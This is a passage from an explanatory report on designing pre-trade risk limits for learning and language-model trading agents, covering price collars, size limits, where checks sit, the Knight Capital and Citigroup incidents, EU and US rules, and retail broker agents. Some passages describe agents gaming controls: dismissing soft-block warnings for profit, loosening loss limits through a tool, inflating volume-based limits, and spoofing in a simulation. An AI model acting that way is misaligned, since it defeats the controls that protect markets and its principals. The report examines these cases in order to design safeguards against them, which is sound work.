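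The ceiling limits how wide the band can grow, but it does not stop the reference from drifting. To guard against drift, the program can add a wider, fixed band around the day's opening price. A 5 per cent limit would block the fifth purchase in the first example. Similarly, for CME products that have both a daily limit and a moving band, the daily limit takes priority.

Another option is to let the outer band move, but slowly. FYERS's *revised dynamic price bands and fo segment rules*, a notice from an Indian broker, describes how India's National Stock Exchange moves the band on a derivatives contract in stages. After the first few changes, the next two each move the band by 3 per cent of the previous close after a 30-minute wait, and later ones move it by 2 per cent after 60 minutes. Both sides of the band move together. If the previous close is 1,000 and the band runs from 900 to 1,100,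 an upward change of 3 per cent moves it to 930 to 1,130. An agent can still push the price against such a band, but each of these later changes takes at least half an hour, which gives people time to notice.

### Exchange bands as models

Exchanges publish their widths, so they are a natural place to look for a starting value:

| Market | Reference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| US stocks in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and heavily traded funds, above $3 | Mean of the past five minutes | 5% |
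| Other US stocks above $3 | Same | 10% |
| US stocks from $0.75 to $3 | Same | 20% |
| US stocks overnight, from December 2026 | Close and 7:45 p.m. price | 20%, with a minimum in dollars |
| CME stock index futures, overnight | 3 p.m. fixing price | 7% |
| CME energy, metal and cryptocurrency futures | Prices in the past 60 minutes | 10%, then a two-minute halt |
| CME crude oil order band (2023) | Last price | $0.50 |

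The 5 and 20 per cent daytime widths for US stocks double in the last 25 minutes of trading. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* gives the CME percentages, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the 3 p.m. reference.

None of these widths adjusts automatically to current volatility, although CME's staff can widen or suspend the order bands when prices move quickly. The US daytime widths vary only by category. According to the operating committee's figures for 2025, ordinary shares in the 10 per cent category had almost three times the average quote volatility of those in the 5 per cent category. The shares in the 10 per cent category priced above $3 also reached the edge of their band almost three times as often per stock, even though the band was twice as wide. Doubling the width evidently did not offset the difference in volatility. Smaller companies may also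 have more sudden news, so this does not prove that their bands are too narrow.

When the best bid reaches the upper band, or the best offer reaches the lower one, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If the order is neither filled nor cancelled in that time, trading pauses for five minutes. There were 97,195 limit states in 2025, and about 11 per cent of them led to a pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee concluded that the bands needed no recalibration, based on counts of events by time of day, type of security and volatility. These counts do not separate errors from real price moves, so they cannot show how often the bands were wrong.

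How a width was chosen also matters. The exchanges chose 20 per cent for overnight trading because existing overnight venues used it, and they plan to propose revised bands after collecting data. According to FIA, CME calculates its daily limits for grain futures by averaging past prices, for instance over 45 days, and multiplying the average by a percentage chosen to cover 99 per cent of daily moves. For corn, the percentage was 7. CME repeats the calculation twice a year.

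Collar widths set in dollars need particular care because the same width is a larger percentage of a lower price. Fifty cents is 0.6 per cent of an $80 barrel of oil. The June 2020 contract settled at $12.80 on the day before the pause described above, and fifty cents is 3.9 per cent of that price.

A firm can copy these methods but should not copy the widths. On the calm day, 5 per cent is 49 one-minute standard deviations. A band that wide protects the market from extreme trades, but it would admit almost any pricing error a single agent is likely to make. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, says firms should set their own pre-trade controls and not rely solely on those of the exchange.

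### Size limits

A size limit can be a fixed quantity, a share of recent volume or a multiple of the depth displayed in the order book. The table compares a limit of 1,500 shares, 10 per cent of the past five minutes' volume, and half the depth at the best five prices on the other side:

| Market | Five-minute volume | Depth | Fixed limit | Volume limit | Depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
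| After sudden news | 60,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 500 |
| Quiet hour | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 400 | 1,500 |

After the news, volume rises while depth shrinks. The volume limit then allows an order six times the total size displayed at those prices. The depth limit adjusts correctly after the news, but in the quiet hour it allows an order equal to more than a third of five minutes' trading. Taking the smallest of the three limits gives 1,500, 500 and 400 shares. A tighter volume limit also slows the agent down, which can make large trades more expensive.

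A fixed quantity limit is the easiest to check and the agent cannot influence it, but a single number rarely suits many stocks. In 2016 the broker Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million over limits that were far too high. In July 2011, most orders from one of its business units faced limits of $250 million and between 5 and 25 million shares, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a legal blog post. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the broker allowed 5 million shares per order in a thinly traded stock, and that its ineffective limits led to at least 15 market disruptions from late 2012 to mid-2014. These included 99 per cent falls in two stocks and a drop of almost 3 per cent in Google's shares in less than a second, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines Merrill Lynch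 $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes* (2016).

A limit based on volume would have scaled with each stock, but the agent can raise it by trading. Suppose other traders exchange 15,000 shares every five minutes, and the agent sends one order of the maximum size each minute. If the program includes the agent's trades in the volume, the limit q settles where

q = 0.1 × (15,000 + 5q)

which gives 3,000 shares, twice the intended limit. With ten such orders in five minutes, the equation has no solution and the limit keeps growing. If the program excludes the agent's trades, the limit stays at 1,500. Ten orders would still add up to 15,000 shares, as much as everyone else trades, so a limit on each order needs a cumulative limit beside it. ESMA expects firms to apply volume or value limits to the whole parent order as well as to the child orders cut from it.

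Displayed depth can also overstate how much the market can absorb, so the program should leave out the agent's own orders and guard against other traders' false ones. It can, for example, use the lowest depth of the past ten seconds, so that the limit falls at once when orders disappear but rises only after new ones have stayed in the book. Hidden orders cause the opposite error, because the market can then absorb more than it displays.

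The firm also needs a limit in money, because an order for 1,500 shares is worth $150,000 at a price of $100 and $1.5 million at $1,000. ESMA's list of required controls includes maximum values, maximum volumes, price collars, message limits and throttles on repeated automated execution.

### Calibrating and reviewing the limits

ESMA leaves the calibration method to each firm but expects the firm to document it and support it with quantitative data. The firm should consider the type of trading, the instruments and venues, its risk tolerance, and price levels, liquidity and volatility. It should also consider the possible effect of the full range of signals its trading system can act on, whether or not they come from deterministic technology.

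ESMA describes firms that use reinforcement learning, deep learning, neural networks and generative AI to produce signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. Firms should consider the risks of such signals when they design their limits. The guidance does not explain how to determine a signal's full range or discuss agents whose learned policy chooses the orders itself. For such an agent, the simulation with unusual and corrupted inputs is a reasonable substitute, although no finite set of inputs can cover everything the policy might do.

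ESMA considers it good practice for firms, where feasible, to measure the market impact of their orders and adjust their limits during the session to reflect that impact and market conditions. If the agent's purchases are raising the price by 0.5 per cent a minute, the firm should reduce the size limit. A collar that widens with total volatility would give the agent more room, so the program has to separate the agent's impact from other volatility, at least roughly, before it adjusts any limit. If many firms use similar formulas, their collars will widen and narrow together.

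Automatic updates also make it less clear when a limit has changed. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as new thresholds or retrained machine-learning components, and it warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change. To address this, a firm can treat the formula as the limit. Risk and compliance staff approve k, λ, the floor and the ceiling, and the developer tests the formula over the full range of widths it can produce. The width can then move within that range without a new test, but a change to any of the four settings requires one.

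Firms must test their limits before first use, after a major change to the algorithm that governs them, and after an incident or market change that could make them ineffective. For a learning agent, the firm should also test them after every retraining, stock split and change in tick size. ESMA sets no fixed interval for recalibrating the limits. The interval should depend on how quickly the inputs change.

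ESMA also expects firms to record, at a minimum, how often each limit blocks an order. In the earlier test, a collar with k = 6 blocked 15 sensible orders in 100,000. If blocks were independent, that count would typically vary by about four, and a count above 27 would justify a review. But blocks cluster on volatile days, so some of these reviews will find nothing wrong.

A count of zero is harder to interpret. The agent may be sending only sensible orders, or the limit may be so high that it never matters, as at Merrill Lynch. The firm can distinguish the two by recording how close orders come to the limit. If the largest order in a year is 40,000 shares and the limit is 5 million, the limit is 125 times the largest order and won't catch one that is slightly too large. ESMA's "soft blocks", which alert staff below the hard limit, provide similar information. An alert at k = 4 would produce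 far more data than a block at k = 6, and a sudden rise in alerts after retraining would show that the agent had begun pricing orders closer to the edge of the band.

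## Placing limits in the agent, at the broker and at the exchange

A developer can build a limit of 20 lots per order into the agent. The firm can also enforce the limit in a separate risk system, its broker can apply it at the gateway, and the exchange can reject larger orders. The information available about the order differs across these four places, as do the people who can change the limit.

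### One order, four checks

Suppose a firm runs two agents in the same futures contract and allows them a combined position of 30 lots. Agent A holds nothing and tries to buy 20 lots. Its own position limit is 25, so its mask permits the order. But Agent B already holds 15 lots. The firm's risk system counts both positions and blocks the order because the total would be 35.

Without the risk system, the order would go on to the broker. If Agent B uses a different broker, one broker knows of 20 lots and the other of 15, and neither has a reason to block an order. The exchange checks the order against price and size rules that apply to everyone, and 20 lots at the current price is an ordinary order.

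| Place | Information available | Who can change the limit | When it acts | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | This agent's observations, task and orders | The agent's developers | Before the order exists | A bug, retraining or a new model removes it |
| Firm's risk system | Orders from all the firm's agents and traders | Risk and compliance staff | Before the order leaves the firm | Some orders bypass it, or its positions are out of date |
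| Broker's gateway | One client's orders through this broker | The broker | Before the order reaches the exchange | The limit is too loose, or the client has positions elsewhere |
| Exchange | All orders on this exchange | The exchange | When the order arrives | The limit suits the whole market and admits one firm's errors |

Code inside the agent can use information that is often unavailable at the other three places. For example, it can consider that a sale of 500 shares is part of a parent order for 50,000 that must finish by the close. The broker may receive only the child orders.

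None of the four places has a record of what several firms do on several exchanges. Kurshan and colleagues propose filling this gap with software agents that regulators would run on anonymised data from many firms. They also propose independent audits, and would keep the layers separate so that an attacker who takes over one does not control the rest. No regulator is known to run this design.

### What a limit inside the agent adds

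Suppose an agent must buy 30 lots before the close and the broker rejects any order above 10. An agent that trained with this cap learns to start early enough to send three orders. One that trained without it may learn to wait until the last second and send a single order for 30 lots. The broker rejects that order, and the agent buys nothing before the close.

An internal limit also saves messages. A rejected order takes time and may use up part of the agent's message budget, depending on how the broker or exchange counts messages.

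In its 2026 briefing, ESMA favours internal limits as one part of a firm's controls, and wants firms to hard-code them within the algorithm where possible, so that it cannot submit an order that exceeds them. For a learned policy, these limits have to be fixed code that acts on the neural network's output, such as a mask or a projection, because further training can change every weight in the network itself.

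### When the gateway rejects an order

An agent that trained without the gateway's rules can keep sending an order that the gateway rejects. In the earlier example, the agent with four actions assigned a probability of 0.58 to buying 10 lots, which its position limit prohibited. If only the gateway enforces the limit, it rejects that order, and the agent's holdings and the market stay much as they were. The agent therefore chooses the same order again with a probability of about 0.58. On average, it receives 1.4 rejections before it tries something else.

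Developers often turn off random choice in live trading, so that the agent always takes the action with the highest score. If that action were a prohibited order, the agent would repeat it until its observation changed, which at one decision a second would mean 60 rejections a minute.

An agent may keep sending orders that the gateway rejects, even after further training. A rejected order earns nothing and changes nothing, so it is worth exactly as much to the agent as doing nothing. When doing nothing is the best choice, the agent therefore has no reason to prefer it to sending an order that will be rejected. A small penalty for each rejection makes doing nothing the better option.

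No published test seems to examine how learning trading agents respond when a gateway rejects their orders. The closest evidence comes from Huang and Ontañón's experiments in a strategy game, where agents chose many invalid actions after their masks were removed. A trading agent that behaved this way would send its gateway many prohibited orders.

Rejections do more damage when the gateway or exchange stops one of two paired orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK regulator that supervises large banks and investment firms, describes a case from May 2018. A client asked Citigroup's London broker-dealer to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit on single orders, which Citigroup's execution system did not check. Staff noticed the rejected purchase,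 split it in two and got the larger piece, 2 million shares, into the closing auction with no limit on its price. They did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

People made those decisions, but an agent that retries each rejected order separately could do the same. Citigroup later added the exchanges' limits to its execution system. A developer can do the equivalent by building the gateway's rules, rejection messages and delays into the training simulator and including the current limits in the agent's observations. It also makes sense for a program outside the policy to pause related orders after a rejection and stop the agent after, say, three identical rejections.

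### What a limit outside the agent adds

A limit outside the agent keeps working when the agent changes. Suppose action 3 means "buy 5 lots" and action 4 means "buy 10 lots". A developer retrains the agent with a new action list in which action 3 means "buy 10 lots", but forgets to update the mask. Near the position limit, the mask still removes action 4 and permits action 3, so the agent can send a 10-lot order that should have been blocked. A check outside the agent examines the finished order, so it does not depend on the numbering and works equally well if the firm replaces the agent with a language model.

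Separation also keeps control of the limit away from people who benefit from loosening it. A developer whose bonus depends on the agent's profit should not be able to raise the agent's position limit alone.

An external check has to come after the last program that can create or change an order. Knight Capital, a large US broker and trading firm, learned this in 2012.

### Knight Capital's missing last check

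Knight used an automatic router to split customers' parent orders into child orders and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest the function.

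In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on the old function. On 1 August, when customers' orders arrived with this flag, the seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started the old function, which sent child orders without stopping.

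The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions worth another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

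Knight had checks against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled some orders internally. All of them came before the router. The 212 parent orders were legitimate, so there was nothing for these checks to block. No check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A suitable condition is

shares traded + live child orders + new child order ≤ size of parent order

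For a parent order of 500 shares, this stops the router at 500. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information.

Knight's other safeguards also failed to stop orders:

- A cap kept order prices within 9.5 per cent of the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these had.
- The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but the limit had no link to the programs that sent orders.
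- A monitoring screen displayed positions without their limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the old function before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's position limits for trading groups also left out live orders, so they did not measure the worst-case position. Even a correct measurement would not have helped if it appeared only on a screen, because at that speed a limit has to block orders without waiting for a person.

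### Who must control the checks in the United States

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for firms that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system. The rule covers their own trading as well as their customers'. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

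The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The firm must apply those limits to each customer's total and to its own. Its controls must also block orders in securities that the firm or customer may not trade, keep unauthorised people off the trading systems, and give surveillance staff immediate reports of trades. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

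The broker-dealer must keep all these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff allow a broker-dealer to hand specific regulatory checks to a client only if the client is also a broker-dealer, is in a better position to apply them and is not trading for its own account. The broker-dealer can use another company's software, but it has to keep exclusive control of the software and investigate it properly instead of relying on the seller's claims.

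A customer's action mask therefore cannot replace the broker's own check, however well the mask works, because the customer can change it. In the Knight case, the SEC found that the firm had broken the rule by having no adequate control immediately before its router sent orders to the market. So a broker-dealer that runs its own learning agent should put a check after both the agent and any program that splits or routes its orders.

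### Five controls in the European Union

EU law is more specific about the checks themselves. Article 15 of RTS 6, the EU's detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm, requires five:

| Control | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Price collar | How far an order's price can be from a reference price |
| Maximum order value | The amount of money in one order |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares or contracts in one order |
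| Maximum message limit | The number of submissions, changes and cancellations |
| Repeated automated execution throttle | How many times a strategy can run before a person has to re-enable it |

The execution throttle is the control that best fits Knight's fault. Small child orders at ordinary prices can pass a price collar and both size limits indefinitely, but a throttle stops the strategy after a set number of repetitions.

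ESMA expects firms to apply the controls to every order they send to a trading venue, including market makers' quotes. A firm may omit a control that is irrelevant to its trading, or that serves the same purpose as another, if it justifies the omission in its annual self-assessment. Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together.

The briefing also distinguishes hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which ESMA strongly recommends. A hard block stops an order, and traders must not be able to override it, even with someone else's consent. Before the order can go through, the firm must review the limit thoroughly and involve risk and compliance staff in any change to it. A soft block warns the trader as an order approaches a limit. The trader can dismiss the warning, preferably by entering something again so that the dismissal takes some thought.

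If a learning agent can dismiss a soft block's warning without penalty, it will learn to send the order and then the dismissal whenever it expects the trade to be profitable. The warning should therefore go to a person, or to a program that the agent cannot influence, and the order should wait for the answer.

A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a trading venue must have its own checks, separate from any the client applies. The client's controls do not reduce the firm's duties. Only the firm may be able to set or change the limits in its checks, which should reflect the client's credit and risk limits. The firm may use software from another company or the exchange if it keeps sole control of those limits.

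This is clear when one client uses one provider, but less so when one company's agent generates orders and another company executes them. ESMA treats the executing company as responsible for complying with RTS 6. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS says it is unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant only outsourced trading. Until that is settled, a company that executes orders from someone else's agent should assume it needs a full set of controls.

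### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader's own check did not catch the mistake. One field on the screen was supposed to display the basket's value, calculated from an external price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see for a sale.

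A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were for hard blocks and the rest were soft. The warning about the basket's total value gave no amount, again because the price was missing. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without reading the list. A final pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

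| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

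The trader cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after sending it. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges across Europe. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the FCA and PRA later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The layers worked to some extent, since most of the erroneous value never reached an exchange. But each hard block applied to a single stock, and the limit of $2 billion per stock was about 34 times the value of the entire basket that the trader meant to sell. A hard block on the basket's total would have cancelled everything, but there was none. The system displayed that total and only prompted the trader to confirm it.

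Monitoring was too slow to make up for this. The team on duty received 284 alerts about large orders and did not escalate them. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled.

A missing price, like an out-of-date one, should block the order. Citigroup's system instead substituted a number that made the order look right.

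### How copies of a rule drift apart

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, but the London desk used the same order system without one. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup added a limit of $4 billion in London, the same level as in New York. This is about 69 times the intended sale. A mistake that multiplied the basket by 50 would produce orders worth $2.9 billion and pass, so stopping smaller errors would still depend on other limits.

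The same firm's records show several other ways that limits can diverge. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved more than 5 per cent after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised that threshold to 15 per cent, and they did not review it again until after the 2022 incident. The FCA concluded that a 5 per cent threshold would have suspended more of the erroneous orders.

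Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders also made about 985 changes to a maximum value in a quoting system without the approval that Citigroup's policy required. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit. The PRA reports that the traders did not know they needed approval. The actual limits could therefore differ from the approved ones unintentionally. In another case, Citigroup's technology staff had still not made a requested limit change after six months.

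Removing a redundant check can be as dangerous as changing one. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a check in its order router because an earlier system already performed it. A software bug switched off three other checks at the same time, including one that detected duplicate orders. In May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second in one stock. The exchange noticed, and Citigroup's staff stopped the router after it had generated 1,066,493 orders. The firm's own monitoring gave no warning because it relied on one of the disabled checks.

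With a learning agent, drift has different effects depending on its direction:

| Limit in the agent | Limit at the gateway | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 shares | 400 shares | The gateway rejects orders from 401 to 500 shares, which the agent did not plan for |
| 400 shares | 500 shares | The agent trades less than it could, and nobody may notice |
| None, because of a bug | 500 shares | The gateway stops large orders, and rejections reveal the bug |
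| 500 shares | None, because of a bug | Nothing happens until the agent's limit also fails |

The last case is the most dangerous because it produces no symptoms, so a firm can find it only by testing the gateway directly, for example with orders just above the limit in a test environment. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following orders through all of them. Sending test orders that bypass the agent's mask through every later stage would cover both the individual checks and the connections between them.

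The firm can store each limit once and have both the agent and the firm's risk system read it from there, so that their limits stay the same. It can still keep the two programs separate so that one bug cannot disable both. If a stored limit is wrong, both programs will apply it, but the broker's independently chosen limit provides some protection.

Making the agent's limit slightly tighter than the gateway's also helps to detect faults. If the agent may send at most 450 shares and the gateway accepts 500, a working agent never triggers a rejection for size. Any such rejection is then evidence of a fault, and the gateway can stop the agent at once. The tighter limit blocks some trades that the gateway would accept, and the margin has to be wide enough to allow for delays in updating positions.

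### AI agents at retail brokers

By 2026, retail customers could connect language-model agents to their brokerage accounts, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use other software. The customer controls the agent, or rents it from an AI company, and the broker controls the gateway.

NinjaTrader, a futures broker, has a beta version that trades only simulated money. According to NinjaTrader's *Pre-Trade Risk*, an agent's orders go through the same checks on the broker's servers as orders that the customer places by hand. The servers first check whether the account may trade the product at all. A risk engine then checks margin, order size, position limits and price validity. The agent receives one of four replies:

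| Reply | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| OK | The platform has accepted the order, which is live | Count it towards the worst-case position |
| Blocked | The account lacks permission, and the server sent nothing | Stop, because resending will not help |
| Rejected | The risk engine or a later step declined the order | Reduce it, choose another contract or ask the customer |
| Failed | The exchange rejected the order after acceptance, or the server lost track of it after 15 seconds | Find out whether the order is live before resending |

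The last reply is the hardest to handle. If the server loses track of an order to buy 5 lots and the agent sends it again, both orders may fill and leave the agent with 10. NinjaTrader also offers a dry run, which puts a proposed order through the same checks without sending it. The agent can therefore find out that an order would break a limit before sending it, although the account can change between the dry run and the real order.

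The agent and the customer share the account's limits. Suppose the position limit is 10 contracts and the agent holds 4, so it can buy 6 more. If the customer then buys 5 by hand, the agent can buy only 1. An internal mask that counts only the agent's trades would still permit 6, so the agent has to fetch the account's position from the broker.

Customers can also set separate caps and a list of permitted products for the agent's connection. They do this on the screen where they approve the connection, outside the agent's conversation. Orders that only close positions are exempt from the caps, so the agent can still reduce a position. The account's daily and weekly loss limits are less secure, because one of the available software tools can change them. An agent that can use that tool without the customer's confirmation can loosen those limits.

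Robinhood, a US retail broker, launched its version with real money in May 2026. It relies mainly on a separate account. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that the agent can read data from all the customer's accounts but can trade only in a dedicated one. The agent can use only the funds the customer deposits there (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This limit works without a model of the agent's behaviour and still applies if the customer switches agents.

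The customer can also review each trade. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says approvals are on by default, but customers can let the agent trade without them. An approval works like a soft block and has the same weakness as Citigroup's pop-up, because a customer who has approved fifty sensible trades in a row may not read the next one. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that simulates a stock order and returns warnings, separate from the tool that places the order. A customer can tell the agent to run the simulation every time, but this is not a hard limit because a language model may not follow the instruction.

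At launch, agents could trade only stocks and could not sell short. Finder reports that Robinhood later added options and cryptocurrencies, and that customers had opened about 200,000 agent accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them. That averages about $8,000 of trading per account, so a single agent is unlikely to move the price of a large stock. However, many agents built on the same language model could send similar orders at the same time.

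Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and that customers are responsible for their trades. Rule 15c3-5 applies to orders rather than agents, so a broker with market access still has to check every order it sends to the market, whether a person or a program wrote it.

NinjaTrader lists checks on permissions, margin, size, exposure and prices, but no rule for sequences, such as the lock on large displayed orders. Robinhood's agents have tools for placing and cancelling orders, the actions that such a sequence requires. Few retail customers could build a shield themselves, so the broker is the natural place for one. The broker has the complete record of the account's orders and trades, and its rule would still apply after the customer changed agents. Post-trade surveillance can catch some of the same conduct, but only after other traders have responded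 to the misleading order.

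## Measuring what the limits cost

A limit costs little if it blocks only orders that would have lost money or broken the law, but a lot if it keeps the agent from finishing its task. The number of rejected orders does not distinguish the two cases, so a firm has to compare the agent's trading with and without the limit.

### The same market with and without the limit

An agent's results usually vary far more between days than between two sensible limits. Suppose its trading cost has a standard deviation of 2 basis points from day to day, with or without a cap. If the firm tests each version on 100 different days, the standard error of the difference is

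√(4/100 + 4/100) = 0.28 basis points

and a true cost of 0.1 would disappear in the noise. If both versions trade on the same 100 simulated days and their results have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error falls to

√((4 + 4 − 2 × 0.95 × 4)/100) = 0.06 basis points

Testing each control on "the same day" means keeping only outside events the same, because the agent's orders change later prices. In TradeGauntlet, Nandi and colleagues generate the changes in the stock's underlying value and other traders' random orders before each session, so every control faces the same draws. Replaying historical data also fixes what everyone else did, but the agent's orders then cannot move the price, so the test leaves out one of the main benefits of a size cap.

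The firm also has to decide which agent to test. As described earlier, an agent that trained with a cap can plan for it, while one that trained without it may wait too long. Testing both agents with and without the cap gives four combinations, shown here with invented trading costs in basis points:

| | Runs without the cap | Runs with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the cap | 2.0 | 3.0 |
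| Trained with the cap | 2.1 | 2.2 |

In this example, the cap costs 1.0 basis point on the day the firm switches it on and 0.2 after retraining. A firm that tested only the blocked agent would overstate the long-run cost fivefold. The run in the bottom-left cell shows whether the retrained agent still follows the rule once the cap is off. Each row needs several training runs, because two identically trained agents can differ by more than 0.2 basis points.

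An agent can do badly under a limit because the limit lowers the best achievable reward or because the agent has not learned to trade well within it. *No-Regret Revenue Maximization in Sequential Market Making Under Inventory Constraints* (2026), a theoretical study of market makers that must start and end with no holdings, describes the standard benchmark for separating these two causes. The benchmark is the expected reward of the best strategy that satisfies the constraints on average. Suppose the best unrestricted strategy earns 100, the best one within the limit earns 90, and the agent earns 70. The limit then accounts for 10 of the 30-point shortfall, and imperfect learning accounts for the other 20.

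However, a constraint is easier to satisfy on average than every day. A strategy that ends half its days 10 lots long and the other half 10 lots short has average holdings of zero, but no agent under a hard limit could copy it. The benchmark of 90 may therefore be too high, and part of the 20 may really be a cost of the limit.

### Choosing what to measure

For an agent that has to buy or sell a fixed quantity, the main measure is implementation shortfall, the difference between the price when the decision to trade was made and the average price obtained. Suppose a firm decides to sell 100,000 shares at 100.00. The agent sells 80,000 at an average of 99.98, and the price then falls to 99.50 with 20,000 unsold. On the shares it sold, the shortfall is 2 basis points. If the firm values the rest at 99.50, the shortfall on the whole order is

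(80,000 × 0.02 + 20,000 × 0.50)/100,000 = 0.116 dollars a share

or 11.6 basis points. A limit that prevents the agent from finishing can therefore look cheap if the firm counts only completed trades. Even 11.6 is too low, because selling the last 20,000 shares would push the price down further. The firm should report the completed quantity next to the shortfall.

For a market maker, profit and inventory matter more. If an agent ends the day with 20 lots valued at the midpoint, its profit doesn't yet include the cost of closing them. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) have their learning agent and the simple programs they compare it with close their positions with a market order at the end of each session. During training, they also penalize the agent for holding inventory, but they leave this penalty out of the reported results, which makes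 agents trained with different penalties comparable.

A firm also needs to know how the agent performs on bad days. One measure is conditional value at risk, the average result on the worst 5 per cent of days. With 100 test days, this average uses only five of them, so estimating it takes a much longer test than estimating the mean.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Saidd's currency agent earned a higher return with ten actions than with three, but its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) was only 0.77 with ten actions, compared with 2.43 with three. A firm should choose its main measure before running the test, or it may pick the one that favours the limit it already prefers.

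Lost profit is also not always a cost. Byrd's unrestricted agent, for example, made money by spoofing, and a limit that removes that profit is doing what it should. Nandi and colleagues estimate how much a strategy gains from moving the price with displayed orders. They run it twice, once with quotes that respond to the order book and once with quotes that do not. But an honest program that renewed its quotes every five minutes also gained 10.7 tick-lots a session from the response, so a fall in this gain does not prove that a limit has stopped manipulation.

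### A selling agent with and without a shield

Borjigin and He compared a learning agent that had hard limits with one that did not. Each agent had to sell 100,000 shares in a 390-minute day on two simulated exchanges, among more than 1,000 other simulated traders. Every minute, it chose how much to sell on each exchange and the lowest price it would accept. For the agent with limits, a projection step, which they call a shield, capped sales at 10 per cent of each exchange's volume and kept prices within 0.5 per cent of the best bid.

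The shielded agent trained on 4,000 simulated days, and the unshielded agent had the same training setup without the shield. Both were then tested on 100 new days, along with two fixed schedules. The even schedule sold the same quantity every minute. The volume schedule sold more when the market was busy and had the advantage of being given the day's volume pattern in advance. All four sold every share.

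| | Shielded agent | Unshielded agent | Volume schedule | Even schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall (basis points) | 2.15 | 2.05 | 2.45 | 2.80 |
| Standard deviation between days | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Largest share of a minute's volume | 9.8% | 15.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Violations per day | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

The shield added 0.10 basis points to the average shortfall, or $100 on a $10 million order. The difference was not statistically significant (p was about 0.3), and Borjigin and He conclude that the two agents perform equally well on average. The experiment makes a large cost unlikely, but it does not show that the cost is zero. A p-value of 0.3 for a difference of 0.10 implies a standard error of about 0.10, so the data are compatible with anything from a saving of 0.1 basis points to a cost of 0.3, which would be 14 per cent of the shortfall.

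The shielded agent's results were also more consistent. Borjigin and He report that its worst 5 per cent of days were less costly, but give no figures. If daily shortfalls followed a normal distribution, the average shortfall on those days would be about 5.9 basis points with the shield and 7.2 without it. A firm that worries about bad days could reasonably prefer the shielded agent on performance alone.

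The printed margins of error may be unreliable. With a standard deviation of 1.8 over 100 days, the 95 per cent margin on the shielded agent's average should be about 0.35, but the paper gives 0.10. The comparison between the agents depends on their paired daily differences, for which the paper gives only the p-value.

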